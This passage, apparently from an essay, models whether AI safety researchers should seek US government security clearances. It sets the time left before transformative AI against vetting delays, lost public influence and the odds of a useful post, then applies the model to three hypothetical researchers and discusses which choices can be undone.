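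- In November, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, warns against any plan that fails if 2027 is decisive, and against any that fails if it isn't.
- In June, the median date for AGI in a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and successful forecasters was 2050. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the cost, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

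In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside companies to dispute the short forecasts. At OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, AI could succeed 80% of the time on real work tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. At Google, the figure was about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks implied that AI could handle tasks more than 30 times as long. But Naam had little data from Anthropic, the company whose progress changed Kokotajlo's mind.

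In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that both experts and successful forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to take forecasts of 2027 seriously, though 18 months of results can't show who is right about the next decade.

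### A simple model

A small model can show how the wait affects the choice. All its inputs are illustrations, not estimates. One year of the researcher's public work is worth 1, and the other inputs are:

- **H**, the number of years in which the researcher's work still matters;
- **d**, the years spent waiting for the clearance and a useful post;
- **s**, the share of their public work's value that they lose by being cautious;
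- **p**, the chance of being both cleared and well placed;
- **a**, the value of a year in such a post.

Staying outside gives H. Applying gives:

d(1 − s) + p(H − d)a + (1 − p)(H − d)(1 − s)

The first term is the value of the cautious public work during the wait. The second is the value of the post multiplied by the chance that the application succeeds. The third covers failure, after which the researcher stays cautious, perhaps because they hope to try again.

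Suppose the wait is one year, caution reduces the value of public work by 30%, and the chance of success is 40%. The table shows how valuable the post must be for applying to be the better choice.

| H | Applying gives | Applying wins if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | 0.7 + 1.2a + 1.26 = 1.96 + 1.2a | a > 2.04 ÷ 1.2 = 1.7 |
| 2 years | 0.7 + 0.4a + 0.42 = 1.12 + 0.4a | a > 0.88 ÷ 0.4 = 2.2 |
| 1.5 years | 0.7 + 0.2a + 0.21 = 0.91 + 0.2a | a > 0.59 ÷ 0.2 = 2.95 |

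With four years left (H = 4), a year in the post must be worth 1.7 years of public work to justify applying. If only decisions before January 2029 matter, H is about 2 and that threshold rises to 2.2. If everything important happens in 2027, the post starts too late to justify applying. Even with unlimited time, the threshold is 1.45 because of the value lost to caution.

The chance of success can matter more than the forecast. Cutting H from 4 to 2 raises the threshold from 1.7 to 2.2, while halving p to 0.2 with H still at 4 raises it to 2.7. A researcher may therefore learn more by asking an agency about a particular job than by reading another forecast. A shorter wait helps most when time is short. With 1.5 years left, an interim clearance that halved the wait would lower the threshold from 2.95 to about 1.8.

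Applicants also have some choice about how cautious to be. If a rejected applicant went back to speaking freely, the threshold with H at 4 would fall from 1.7 to 1.25. An applicant who never became more cautious would need a post worth only slightly more than their public work, though speaking freely might reduce their chance of getting the post.

People who are unsure about the forecasts can use their average H, as long as none of the values they consider is shorter than the wait. Someone who thought 1, 2 and 4 years were equally likely would need a value of about 2 for a.

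### Three researchers

The next table applies the model to three imaginary people. Because a is measured relative to each person's own public work, the same value of a means something different for each of them.

| Researcher | d | s | p | Applying gives, if H = 4 | Threshold for a, H = 4 | Threshold for a, H = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early-career US citizen with little public record | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.06 + 0.6a | 1.6 | Cannot win |
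| Well-known critic of AI companies | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.48 + 0.3a | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| Technical evaluator already testing models | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.52 + 2.1a | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The early-career researcher has few readers and so loses little by being cautious, but they need two years to reach a useful post. With four years left, they should probably apply, since even a modest government job could easily be worth 1.6 times their current public work. With only two years left, the post would come too late, and they would do better in a job they could start immediately.

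The critic would lose much more by being cautious and is less likely to pass political vetting. A year in government would have to be worth more than eight years of public work that is already valuable. That might be true of a post with power to stop a dangerous release, but it is unlikely to be true of an advisory one. The critic should usually keep speaking publicly and wait for officials to offer a specific job. If a firm offer raised p to 0.5, the threshold with four years left would fall to 2.

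The evaluator has the strongest case for applying. They already have the skills, an employer may be able to sponsor them, and the threshold is about 1.2 with two or four years left. But they may be able to help agencies without changing jobs. In October 2026, for example, the company Scale published DualChem through a partnership with CAISSI, as a test to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Before applying, the evaluator should find out whether the most useful testing is classified. They should also ask who will run the office, because CAISSI lost two directors within months.

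These results depend on the invented inputs. The public record of what government staff have achieved is too sparse to estimate a reliably, and it isn't much better for p.

### What the model leaves out

A post can have negative value if the researcher makes a reckless programme look responsible or speeds up a dangerous one. Suppose a post had an equal chance of being worth 4 or −1 a year. Its average value would be 1.5, which is below the threshold of 1.7, even though the good outcome is well above it.

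The model also assumes that a successful applicant stays in the post until H runs out. They might instead leave after two years and return to public work with lasting limits on what they could say. Their public work could be worth less than 1 a year because of those limits, or more than 1 if people took a former official more seriously.

One person's best choice may differ from what the field needs. If an equally good candidate would otherwise take the post, the researcher adds little by taking it. Likewise, the field loses little when one of many similar public commentators goes quiet. But if most of the field's well-known critics applied for cleared posts at once, public debate could lose far more than any of them had accounted for.

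### What a researcher can undo

A researcher can withdraw during vetting or resign after being cleared. LawAI says a contractor's employee needs a new clearance only after more than 24 months without access. According to George Washington University's guide, a clearance can be restored without a new SF-86 after a break of less than two years, although special access can require a new form after 60 days. An official who left in early 2028 could therefore return fairly quickly under the next president.

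A candidate can't cancel the lifelong nondisclosure agreement or forget what they have read, so they should settle any doubts about the job, its authority and the rules on publishing before signing. Even before then, a researcher may sell shares in an AI company or stay quiet while Congress debates a law, and withdrawing later won't recover the money or the opportunity to speak.

Ethics rules can also limit what someone does after leaving. LawAI notes that MIT reads these rules as barring staff who worked substantially on a matter as temporary government employees from working on the same matter when they return. LawAI suspects this is overcautious, but an academic should ask their university before accepting even a short appointment.

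Staying outside government can also close off options. A researcher can delay applying by a year, but if they publicly attack the President in that time, a political vetter may save a record that they can't erase.
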